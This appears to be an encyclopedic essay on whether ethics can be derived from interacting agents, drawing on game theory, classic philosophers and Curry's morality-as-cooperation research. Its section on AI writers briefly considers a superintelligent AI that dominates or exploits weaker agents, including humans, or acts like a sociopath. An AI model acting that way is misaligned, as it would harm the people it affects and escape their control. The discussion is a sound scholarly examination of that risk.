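# Can ethics be derived from the existence of interacting agents?

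## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Philosophers have variously traced ethics to the commands of a god, to moral facts that hold whether or not anybody knows them, to human feeling and to custom. Another family of answers starts only from the presence of more than one agent. An agent is anything, whether human, animal or artificial, that selects actions according to how it ranks their outcomes. Some philosophers, economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that once an agent perceives others that it can affect and that can affect it, ethical norms follow from the situation itself. A norm is a regularity of behaviour, such as queuing, that agents maintain by how they react to conformity and deviation, though a different regularity could have held instead. If these writers are right, ethics does not depend on anything specific to human biology or upbringing, and an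 intelligent machine would arrive at it too.

In outline the argument runs:

1. An agent perceives other agents.
2. Each can affect how well things go for the others.
3. Some combinations of actions leave all of them better off than they would be if each simply pursued its own ends.
4. So there are rules that would bring any such agents to those better outcomes.
5. So there is ethics for any such agents.

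The first two steps only describe a meeting. The third is a modest but real assumption. It fails where one agent's gain is always another's loss, but Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work on nuclear strategy is surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), observed that even parties to a conflict rarely have completely opposed interests. The fourth step follows almost directly from the third. If some combination of actions is better for everyone, then "do your part in it" is a rule that would benefit everyone if everyone followed it. The fifth step is the problem, partly because a rule can exist without anyone following it, and partly because "ethics" can mean at least three things.

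Suppose a customer at a market stall pays with a fifty, mistaking it for a twenty, and walks off. The trader runs after the customer with the difference. This is ethical behaviour, which means acting as a norm requires, even if the trader does it only because the regulars are watching. If the trader would have done the same on an empty street, because the customer would otherwise go short, there is also a moral motive, which means caring about others for their own sake. Whether the trader had an obligation to return the money is a further question. If so, keeping it would have been wrong even if nobody was watching and the trader felt no sympathy.

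The argument could support any of three conclusions. The weakest is that ethical behaviour will tend to appear among interacting agents, a stronger one is that moral motives will appear, and the strongest is that obligations exist for any agent in the situation. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Agents may behave well without caring about each other, and they may have obligations that none of them meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes using game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) to explain moral practices from using it to justify them. Showing how a habit of equal sharing would evolve does not show that sharing equally is rational.

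### A single exchange

Even the weakest conclusion depends on what agents do when a rule would benefit them all. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Two agents, A and B, meet once, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Each can pay 1 to give the other 2. If both pay, each ends with 2 − 1 = 1. If neither pays, each has 0. If only one pays, the payer ends with −1 and the other with 2. Now add 1 to every figure, which removes the negative number and changes no comparison between outcomes. Call paying "cooperating" and keeping "defecting", and the results are these, with A's payoff first:

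| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit illustrated the same structure in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) with two soldiers who must each either man a mortar or flee. If both stay, they halt the enemy but will probably be injured. If both flee, the enemy captures them. If only one flees, he escapes and the other dies.

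If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, because cooperating takes 1 from A and A's choice cannot change B's. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not solve the problem, since each still gets 1 more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Ullmann-Margalit's soldiers need something that keeps them at their mortars, and on her account moral norms do this by committing people to keep promises and to punish those who break them.

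A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by an agent's own ranking, which need not be selfish. If A cared about B's gains exactly as much as its own, A would rank the outcomes by their totals. Cooperating would give a total of 4 rather than 3 if B cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if B defects. Cooperation would then dominate, so A would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Decent agents may therefore escape the dilemma, but an argument that relies on their moral motives assumes what the second conclusion was meant to establish.

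The notion of equilibrium helps explain what it takes for a pattern of behaviour to last. An equilibrium (in full a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by departing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Outcomes in which only one agent cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided agents may choose at random between strategies, so the existence of an equilibrium among interacting agents is not evidence of ethics. The relevant questions are which equilibria exist and which one the agents reach. A change of motive can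 add an equilibrium. Suppose each agent would feel guilt that lowers its payoff by more than 1 if it betrayed a cooperator, a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through for agents who move in turn. Betrayal then yields less than 2, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, because neither agent feels guilty about defecting against a defector.

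Evolutionary stability does not assume that agents choose their strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, rare alternatives cannot spread. In a simple model, members of a large population meet at random in pairs, play the game once and leave offspring, or imitators, in proportion to their payoffs. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *p* and averages 2*p*, while a defector averages 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defectors average 1 more than cooperators whatever *p* is, so a few defectors among cooperators spread and a few cooperators among defectors die out. Defection is therefore the evolutionarily stable strategy. As defectors take over, the population's average payoff, 1 + *p*, falls from 2 towards 1.

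Steps one to four of the argument all hold for A and B, but ethical behaviour still does not appear. Getting from the fourth step to the fifth requires something more than the encounter itself.

### From Hobbes to Braithwaite

Thomas Hobbes addressed this difficulty in *Leviathan* (1651) through the Foole, who thinks it sometimes reasonable to break a promise once the other side has kept theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs this as the same dilemma with the parties moving in sequence. If the first party performs, the second gets 2 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so the Foole breaks it. A first party who foresees this expects 0 from performing, so does not perform, and both get 1. Hobbes answered that nobody will make further agreements with a known promise-breaker, so the Foole's choice tends towards self-destruction. This answer extends the dilemma to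 include later agreements and other people who hear about the breach, so it has little force against a Foole who reliably escapes detection.

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), described how people might settle into conventions, such as the keeping of promises, by gradual trial and error, each conforming because of what each expects from the rest. Game theorists now read this as an informal account of equilibrium. Hume also saw that several conventions may serve equally well, and that people may fall in with one simply because it is conspicuous. That makes the content of ethics partly an accident, even if the existence of some ethics is not. (Hume was equally clear that creatures too weak to make their resentment felt would fall outside justice.)

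Immanuel Kant distinguished behaviour from motive. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they had understanding. Each devil would like to be exempt from the law, but all can see that they need laws, and they can arrange institutions under which their bad intentions hold one another in check. The devils would then act in public as if they were good, though Kant did not suppose that this would make them good.

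Game theory reached moral philosophy in 1954, in a Cambridge lecture published the following year. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, worked out geometrically how to arbitrate between two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other's playing. Braithwaite conjectured that the theory might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences. The argument above requires a more ambitious use of the mathematics. As the *Review of Braithwaite Theory of Games Tool for the Moral Philosopher* points out, the lecture starts from a moral problem, how to settle the quarrel justly, and uses game theory to solve it. Its arbitrator already wants a just settlement, unlike two agents who want only to play. Attempts to build a whole moral theory on game theory came later, notably David Gauthier's *Morals by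 Agreement* (1986).

### Versions written with AI in mind

For writers on AI, the argument bears on the practical question of whether a machine more capable than people would come to behave well of its own accord.

Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, gives an evolutionary answer. Many dealings among social animals have the form of a prisoner's dilemma, and a group whose members follow a helpful rule against their own interest can outgrow other groups, conquer them or attract imitators. Hall suggests that genes for "follow the rules, and kill those who break them" might well prosper under those conditions, and that people would inherit a readiness to learn moral codes much as they learn grammar. On Hall's theory, people must also feel right and wrong as something deeper than custom, because otherwise a code would not survive generations of temptation. Hall supports the theory with an analogy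 and general evolutionary reasoning, but offers no model to show that the advantage between groups outweighs the advantage defectors have within each group. Killing rule-breakers would certainly reduce the defectors' advantage. Hall thinks AIs would also evolve consciences in the long run, but only after many societies of AIs had wasted their time fighting each other and died off, and so would rather people built the consciences in.

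Mark Waser's argument relies on foresight instead of selection. Waser claims in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), and again in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2009), that acting ethically is an attractor for goal-driven systems, a state they move towards once they are near enough to it. On this view, people behave badly because they lack foresight or intelligence. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, an agent reasons roughly that it wants what it wants, that it is gregarious by nature, and that a rational community will punish, or refuse to help, anyone who does not act ethically. It therefore decides to be ethical in order to get help and avoid interference. The premise that the agent is gregarious by nature is doubtful. Waser takes the idea of an "obligatorily gregarious" nature from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who was describing human beings,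 a species that cannot survive outside groups, and an agent need not depend on groups in this way.

Waser has also argued that an intelligence with enough foresight will realise that disregarding others works only until they rise up against it. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which intelligence might lead to benevolence (as a means to other goals, as a lasting disposition, or through valuing human welfare for itself) and judged each insufficient, or unlikely without deliberate design. They objected to Waser's argument that an AI might be too powerful for others to threaten. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, replied that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability eventually wins whether or not anybody can threaten the AI. This reply shifts the argument from fear of punishment to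 the usefulness of others, and it leaves open whether the useful others would include humans. Waser concedes that a poorly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

A narrower version of the claim may be easier to defend. Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, suggests that ethics could be an attractor among agents of roughly equal capability. If one group is much more capable than another, Goertzel thinks the likelier result is that members of each group treat each other ethically and the stronger group exploits the weaker. Waser objected in the comments that slavery ended because it was economically worse than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been less capable than their owners, which makes slavery a poor test of what happens between groups of unequal capability. Goertzel also notes that a society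 may have other attractors with very different properties. In the one-off exchange between A and B, mutual cooperation is not an attractor, because even a population with 99 per cent cooperators drifts away from it.

The version with the most explicit assumptions is a three-part essay on the forum LessWrong, which ends with *Morality as Cooperation Part III*. It takes its name from a scientific theory of human morals, presented in *Morality as Cooperation*, on which morality consists of the biological and cultural solutions that people have found to recurring problems of cooperation. The essay extends the idea to intelligent agents of any kind, on five assumptions:

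1. There is a group of intelligent agents that interact and can negotiate with each other.
2. Each has its own objectives, perhaps quite unlike the others', and generally acts selfishly in pursuit of them.
3. Agents can cooperate or defect, with payoffs broadly like those of the prisoner's dilemma.
4. Cooperation is positive-sum. Agents that consistently cooperate gain more over time than agents that do not, and they gain things such as money, power or computing capacity, which help with almost any objective.
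5. Agents can adopt moral codes, meaning limits on what they are willing to do in pursuit of their objectives, and can tell each other about these codes and bargain over them.

The essay infers that such agents will have to work out a shared code. It also borrows from Kant the test of what would happen if everyone acted alike, which is a further step with its own difficulties. The inference assumes much more than that an agent perceives others, since two agents can meet without any means of negotiating, without expecting to meet again, and without wanting any of the same things.

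The third part of the essay considers what happens when its assumptions fail. A single agent has no group and no use for a code. An agent far stronger than the rest can dominate them instead of cooperating, and one that can supply all its own needs has little reason to deal with them. The essay concedes that self-interest does not yield empathy even when all the assumptions hold, and it compares an agent that cooperates only while it benefits to a psychopath. It also does not settle who belongs to the group whose benefit decides what is right. The essay favours drawing that group as widely as is practical, but admits it has no clear reason from first principles for doing so.

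## What an encounter must contain before norms can arise

Two strangers in a waiting room perceive each other, and each could make the other's afternoon better or worse, yet they may never need a rule. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, set out what else has to be present before a norm can arise. They want a definition that fits software as well as people and animals, so they define norms by what a group does and not by what its members feel or believe. On their account a norm is a regularity of behaviour in a community for which four conditions hold:

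1. Influence runs in both directions, so that each agent can affect the others.
2. Each agent has a stake, meaning something it acts to protect or gain. An agent has a stake in its standing, for instance, if it behaves differently when its standing is under threat.
3. The agents have some means of affecting each other's stakes, through reward or punishment.
4. More than one stable outcome is possible, so that communities in similar circumstances can settle on different regularities.

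The first three conditions rule out cases in which agents merely happen to act alike. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same waterhole, they do so because the water is there, and no animal reacts when another drinks elsewhere. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding.

The definition yields three tests. First, an experimenter checks whether the group's members come to behave more alike. Second, the experimenter removes the agents' ability to affect each other's stakes. If the regularity disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it survives, it may still be a norm that members have internalised, provided the same community once enforced it. Third, the experimenter restarts the group many times under similar conditions to see whether it settles on different outcomes. A stable alternative counts only if the group reaches it in at least one run.

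Comparing neighbouring communities is a rough substitute for restarting a human society, which nobody can do. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data on sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The risk of a bad harvest helps explain why landowners and labourers share crops at all, but it does not determine the size of each share.

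### Social pressure that yields no norm

Anagnou and Salge use high-speed trading as an example of a case that fails only the last condition. When prices move, the fastest firm captures the profit, so firms compete to react a few milliseconds before their rivals. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links at 8.5 milliseconds soon made the cable obsolete. Each firm has profits at stake and reduces its rivals' profits by being faster. The pressure is social, since a firm without competitors would not pay for speed. The case fails the last condition because firms in every market of this design race towards the limit of current technology, and no such market settles on a slower pace. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding.

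The firms are in a many-player prisoner's dilemma. All would be better off if none spent more on speed, and a rule against such spending would achieve this. The third and fourth steps of the argument therefore hold, but no such norm appears. No firm can punish another for being fast, so the first to invest would undo any agreement to hold back. Changing the market's design, for example by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, would end the race without any firm becoming more restrained.

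In a simulated market that Anagnou and Salge also discuss, learning algorithms that set prices kept them above the competitive level and punished undercutting with temporary price wars. Over 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at varying prices. These agents meet the conditions for a norm, since they can punish each other and can reach more than one outcome. But they also formed something like a cartel at their customers' expense, so meeting those conditions does not make a norm moral.

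The fourth condition is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive ethics for all interacting agents. Suppose no community could last without forbidding its members to kill each other unprovoked. That rule would be the same on every run, so it would count as social scaffolding under Anagnou and Salge's definition. One way to avoid this problem is to separate the existence of some rule about killing, which may be close to inevitable, from its content. Communities can differ over whom the rule protects and what counts as provocation.

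### What a norm could add

Even where norms are possible, their usefulness depends on how the agents rank the outcomes. In the tables below, 4 is an agent's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's ranking is listed first.

Two neighbouring shopkeepers are deciding whether to light their shopfronts. Each attracts enough custom with a light to cover its cost, and each benefits from the other's light too. This is a harmony game:

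| | B lights | B stays dark |
|---|---|---|
| **A lights** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A stays dark** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each shopkeeper does better by lighting up, whatever the other does. Both get their best outcome when both light up, so a rule requiring it would not change what either does.

In pure coordination the agents want to match each other and do not mind how. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, use the example of two people approaching each other in a hallway during a pandemic:

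| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Under a norm of keeping left, each person knows what to expect of the other. Once both expect the other to keep left, neither gains by keeping right, so the norm can last without punishment.

The stag hunt, which takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, adds risk. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a hare:

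| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A norm can add assurance that the other hunter will hunt stag. How much assurance A needs depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If the figures in the table are amounts and not just rankings, A should hunt stag when the chance that B will do so is above one half. If a share of the stag is worth 100 instead of 4, a chance of just over 1 in 98 is enough. If hunting stag alone gives A −100 instead of 1, A needs to be about 99 per cent sure.

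In the snowdrift game, also known as chicken or hawk–dove, a drift blocks the road for two drivers. Each would rather the other cleared it, but would sooner do all the work than stay stuck:

| | B shovels | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A shovels** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A waits** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In each of the two equilibria, one driver does all the shovelling. A norm such as taking turns, or leaving it to whoever arrived second, can settle which driver shovels so that they don't both wait. Keeping both drivers shovelling is harder, because each would do better by stopping.

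A norm has to do the most in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium and knowing what to expect of the other agent does not help. The payoffs have to change. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes how such changes turn one game into another. A large enough penalty for betraying a cooperator works like the guilt described earlier and turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, while a large enough penalty for every defection turns it into a harmony game. Either penalty requires somebody who is able and willing to impose it.

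### How common each kind is

If two agents have two actions each and no agent ranks two outcomes equally, there are only 78 different games, counting games that differ merely in their labels as one. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer listed them in 1966. Sorting the games in Bruns's table of them by their equilibria, and leaving aside equilibria in which agents choose at random, gives these counts:

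| Kind of game | Number of games | What a norm could add |
|---|---|---|
| One equilibrium, best for both (harmony) | 15 | Nothing |
| Two equilibria, one better for both (stag hunt and similar games) | 6 | Assurance |
| Two equilibria, each agent preferring a different one (snowdrift and similar games) | 6 | A way to choose between them |
| One equilibrium, worse for both than some other outcome (prisoner's dilemma and three relatives) | 4 | A change in the payoffs |
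| One equilibrium, not best for both, but with no outcome that both prefer | 38 | Protection for the existing division, or a different one |
| No equilibrium | 9 | A settled pattern, if something else holds it in place |

Pure coordination is not among the 78 games because it involves ties, where an agent ranks two outcomes equally. Allowing ties raises the number of games to 726, according to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025). The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the 78 in which both agents have a dominant action but would both be better off if neither took it.

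In 53 of the 78 games (the 15 harmony games and the group of 38), agents that each pursue their own ends reach an outcome that no other combination of actions would improve for both. The third step of the argument therefore fails in about two thirds of the catalogue, at least for a single meeting in which neither agent can compensate the other. This count of possible rankings does not show how often agents face each kind of game, or mean that their interests usually clash. *Every Normal-Form Game Has a Pareto-Optimal Nonmyopic Equilibrium* (Brams and Ismail, 2021) lists 21 games with an outcome that is best for both agents. Of the other 57, 45 have one that gives each agent at least its second-best outcome. Agents often have an outcome that both could accept, but in many cases they need no norm to reach it.

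Ullmann-Margalit sorted norms by the problems they solve. Prisoner's dilemma norms hold people to a cooperative outcome that each is tempted to abandon. Coordination norms pick out one of several acceptable arrangements, either through a convention that has developed over time or, when the problem is new, through a decree. Norms of partiality protect an unequal arrangement from the worse-off side, which might otherwise upset it to force a change, even at some loss to itself. Her main example of these is norms of private property.

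This third type fits many of the 38 games in which one agent gets its best outcome and the other does not. It also weakens the link between norms and mutual benefit, because a norm of partiality may last without making everyone better off. Ullmann-Margalit offered the scheme as a rational reconstruction that shows which norms would solve which problems, but the fact that a norm would solve a problem does not explain how people came to have it.

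### An agent beyond reach, and agents with opposed goals

Consider a farm, A, upstream of another, B. A can divert the river or leave it alone, and B can plant rice, which needs the water, or beans, which do not. Nothing B does makes any difference to A:

| | B plants rice | B plants beans |
|---|---|---|
| **A diverts the river** | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A leaves the river** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

A diverts the river every year and B plants beans. Both farms behave regularly, and both have something at stake, but B cannot reward or punish A. For B, A's behaviour is like the climate. If every farm downstream planted beans, that would be environmental scaffolding, like the animals at the waterhole. If A happened to prefer a full river, perhaps for the fishing, B would prosper, and there would still be no norm between them. Bruns and Kimmich include both a harmful and a generous version of such one-sided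 power among their basic games. (Whether A would be wronging B by diverting the river is a separate moral question.)

Influence in both directions also does not establish that two agents have a problem for a norm to solve. Bruns and Kimmich describe a mask that protects only other people. If wearing it neither bothers nor benefits the wearer, each agent's outcome depends entirely on the other's choice, and neither has a reason to wear the mask or to leave it off. All four combinations of choices are then equilibria. The slightest discomfort turns the situation into a prisoner's dilemma, while the slightest benefit to the wearer turns it into a harmony game.

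Strictly opposed goals cause a different difficulty. A guard can watch one of two gates, and a thief must try one of them:

| | Thief tries north | Thief tries south |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard watches north** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **Guard watches south** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |

The guard and the thief affect each other and both have a great deal at stake. But whatever one gains the other loses, so no rule could benefit both. If either follows a pattern, the other exploits it, and the only equilibrium is for each to choose a gate at random with equal chances. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in any two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so neither player has any reason to prefer one equilibrium to another. Meeting again does not help, since they still have nothing to gain jointly.

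Only 3 of the 78 games in the catalogue have strictly opposed rankings, two from the group of 38 and one from the 9 without an equilibrium. Two sides can have incompatible goals without having strictly opposed rankings. Two armies that want the same hill may still each prefer that neither side kills its prisoners, and a norm could secure that shared preference.

### Curry's seven rules

If different kinds of encounter call for different norms, actual moral codes might show the same divisions. Oliver Scott Curry, whose theory of morality as cooperation lent its name to the LessWrong essay, matches types of cooperation to seven rules:

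- help your family
- help your group
- return favours
- be brave
- defer to superiors
- divide disputed resources fairly
- respect others' property

Helping the group corresponds to coordination for mutual benefit, and returning favours corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma. The last four rules concern disputes over resources. Bravery and deference are the two roles in a contest like the snowdrift game, in which one party stands firm and the other gives way. Respect for property settles the same kind of contest in favour of whoever had the thing first, and fair division solves a bargaining problem.

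Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), using ethnographic records from 60 societies. They looked for passages describing the seven kinds of behaviour and recorded whether people regarded the behaviour as morally good or bad. People regarded it as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry later searched records from 196 more societies by computer, in *Moral Universals* (2024), and found similar results.

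This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but much weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation. A study that looks only for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour cannot show how much of morality lies outside them. Critics point to rules about sexual purity, food and the sacred, and to concern for strangers and animals that can offer nothing in return. Curry and colleagues have since proposed that the seven elements combine into more complex moral ideas. This may account for some of the missing rules, but others, such as a ban on eating pork, are hard to explain this way.

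The societies are also all human, so their members share an evolutionary history and a long childhood. The duty to help family, for instance, rests on kin selection, in which a gene spreads by causing its carriers to help relatives who are likely to have copies of it. Agents without relatives would not face the problem this duty addresses, however often they met.

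## Repeated dealings, retaliation and punishment

Unrelated agents may still have reason to follow another of Curry's rules, which is to return favours. Direct reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who have cooperated with oneself, requires only a good chance that the same agents will meet again, not shared ancestry or affection. Hobbes's answer to the Foole relied partly on this.

### How likely another meeting must be

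Suppose that A and B, instead of meeting once, keep playing the exchange in which each can pay 1 to give the other 2. After every round there is a chance *w* that they will play another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. If A thinks about defecting now, the sums are as follows:

1. Defecting gives A 3 instead of 2 in this round, a gain of 1.
2. In every later round both defect, so A gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1 per round.
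3. The expected number of later rounds is *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, which equals *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperating does at least as well as defecting if *w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1, or *w* ≥ 1/2. More generally, if an agent gives up *c* by cooperating and the other agent gains *b*, the condition is *w* ≥ *c*/*b*. If giving up 1 gave the other agent 10, a one-in-ten chance of another round would be enough. Impatience raises the threshold. In the first case, an agent that values a payoff in the next round at 80 per cent of the same payoff now needs *w* to be at least 5/8 rather than 1/2.

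This calculation assumes more than that two agents meet. A and B must recognise each other, see and remember what the other did, and each must lose something when the other stops cooperating. Even then, the calculation shows only that cooperation can last. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how likely another round is, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with one that always defects.

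A known last round removes the cooperative equilibrium. If A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds, they have no future cooperation to protect in the tenth, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite and known. A and B can sustain cooperation when *w* is 1/2, even though they expect only two rounds. They cannot sustain it if they know the game will last exactly a thousand rounds, at least if each is certain that the other will follow the argument back to the first round.

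### Axelrod's tournaments

An agent rarely knows what strategy its partner is following. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which strategies do well under that uncertainty by inviting people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and its partner scored nothing. The first tournament attracted 14 entries. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random.

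The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Anatol Rapoport, who had earlier helped to list the 78 games, submitted it. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, this time with 63 programs and without telling entrants how long the games would be. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. It won on total points by sustaining cooperation with a wide range of programs, while more aggressive entries lost points by defecting against one another. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated at once, it returned to cooperation as soon as its partner did, it was not designed to outscore its partner, and it was simple enough for others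 to understand.

The code for the entries to Axelrod's second tournament survives, but the final code for running it does not. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the old programs working and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod might well have announced a different winner with different random numbers. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth. The researchers corrected a bug in its surviving code, but nobody knows whether the bug affected the original result.

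The mix of entries also suited tit for tat. Many entrants knew that it had won the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it, and on average the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament of 272 strategies, most of which were not among Axelrod's entries. Strategies trained by machine learning took most of the top places, apparently in part by exploiting weaker opponents, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that reciprocity does well among other reciprocators, but weaker evidence that it does well against any mix of strategies.

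### Mistakes and large groups

Tit for tat does badly when players make mistakes. If A and B both play it and A defects once by accident, B retaliates in the next round, A retaliates in the one after, and they keep taking turns to defect. Each then averages 1.5 per round instead of 2. Further mistakes can restore cooperation or produce mutual defection, but over a long game with rare errors the average is still 1.5, the same as if both players chose each move by tossing a coin. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat no longer came first.

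Forgiveness helps, but too much of it makes defection worthwhile. Suppose B always cooperates after A has cooperated, and forgives a share *g* of A's defections by cooperating anyway. Cooperating now lowers A's payoff in this round by 1 and raises the chance that B cooperates in the next round by 1 − *g*. Since B's cooperation is worth 2 to A, A does at least as well by cooperating if 2*w*(1 − *g*) ≥ 1. Even when another round is almost certain, A does better by defecting if B forgives more than half of A's defections.

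Cooperation that depends on retaliation is harder to sustain in larger groups. If each member cooperates only as long as everyone else does, a single mistake can disrupt cooperation. When each member makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, at least one mistake occurs in about one round in ten in a group of 10, and in nearly two rounds in three in a group of 100. If the group overlooked a few defections, each member would be tempted to defect. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* attributes the difficulty to how little control any one player has over the others. Withdrawing cooperation from a large group also hurts the members who did nothing wrong.

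### What patience permits

Game theorists call the general result about repeated games the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. The theorem is that if agents are patient enough and likely enough to meet again, any achievable division of payoffs that gives each agent more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium.

Let *v*<sub>A</sub> be the most A can get when B does whatever leaves A worst off, and define *v*<sub>B</sub> in the same way. Both are 1 in the running example, because each agent can always defect. Suppose A and B could reach the average payoffs (*u*<sub>A</sub>, *u*<sub>B</sub>) by mixing the outcomes in the table over time. If *u*<sub>A</sub> > *v*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> > *v*<sub>B</sub>, then for some *w*\* below 1, an equilibrium with those average payoffs exists whenever *w* is at least *w*\*.

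Mutual cooperation, at (2, 2), is one such pair, but so are many lopsided ones. Suppose A defects in every third round while B always cooperates, and both know that any departure from this pattern will lead to permanent mutual defection. Over three rounds A gets 3 + 2 + 2 and B gets 0 + 2 + 2, so A averages about 2.33 and B about 1.33. B is most tempted to defect in the round just before A's defection, when B could get 3 instead of 2 and avoid the 0 to come. Once *w* reaches about 0.83, even defecting then would leave B worse off. B accepts the arrangement because an average of 1.33 is better than the 1 per round that B would get under mutual defection.

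The folk theorem shows that self-interested agents can sustain a cooperative rule without an outside enforcer, but by the same reasoning they can also sustain rules under which one agent exploits another. The theorem therefore gives only limited support to deriving ethics from the existence of interacting agents.

### Extortion and generosity

In the lopsided pattern above, both agents have to expect the same arrangement. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one agent can impose an unfair division by its own choice of strategy. The running example has a simple case. Suppose A never cooperates after B has defected, and cooperates four times out of five after B has cooperated. If B cooperates in a share *y* of rounds over a long game, A cooperates in 0.8*y* of them. Each agent gets 1, plus 2 whenever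 the other cooperates, minus 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so the averages are:

- A gets 1 + 2*y* − 0.8*y* = 1 + 1.2*y*
- B gets 1 + 1.6*y* − *y* = 1 + 0.6*y*

A's gain over mutual defection is twice B's, whatever B does. B does best by always cooperating, which gives B 1.6 and A 2.2. Press and Dyson therefore concluded that an opponent who simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will give in to the extortion. An opponent who understands what A is doing could refuse to cooperate until A offers better terms, though both would score lower in the meantime.

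A generous strategy reverses the relationship. Suppose an agent always cooperates after its partner has cooperated and forgives one defection in five. By the same kind of calculation, if the partner defects at all, both average less than 2, and the generous agent's shortfall is twice its partner's. The table gives the average payoff to the agent in each row over a long game:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous agent |
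|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 1.67 |
| **Generous agent** | 1.33 | 2 |

The extortioner beats the generous agent when they meet, by 1.67 to 1.33. But two extortioners get only 1 each, because each responds by cooperating less often than the other did, until neither cooperates. In a large population, the generous strategy scores more than extortion against either kind of partner, so it spreads. In a population of two, the extortioner meets only the generous agent, so it scores higher.

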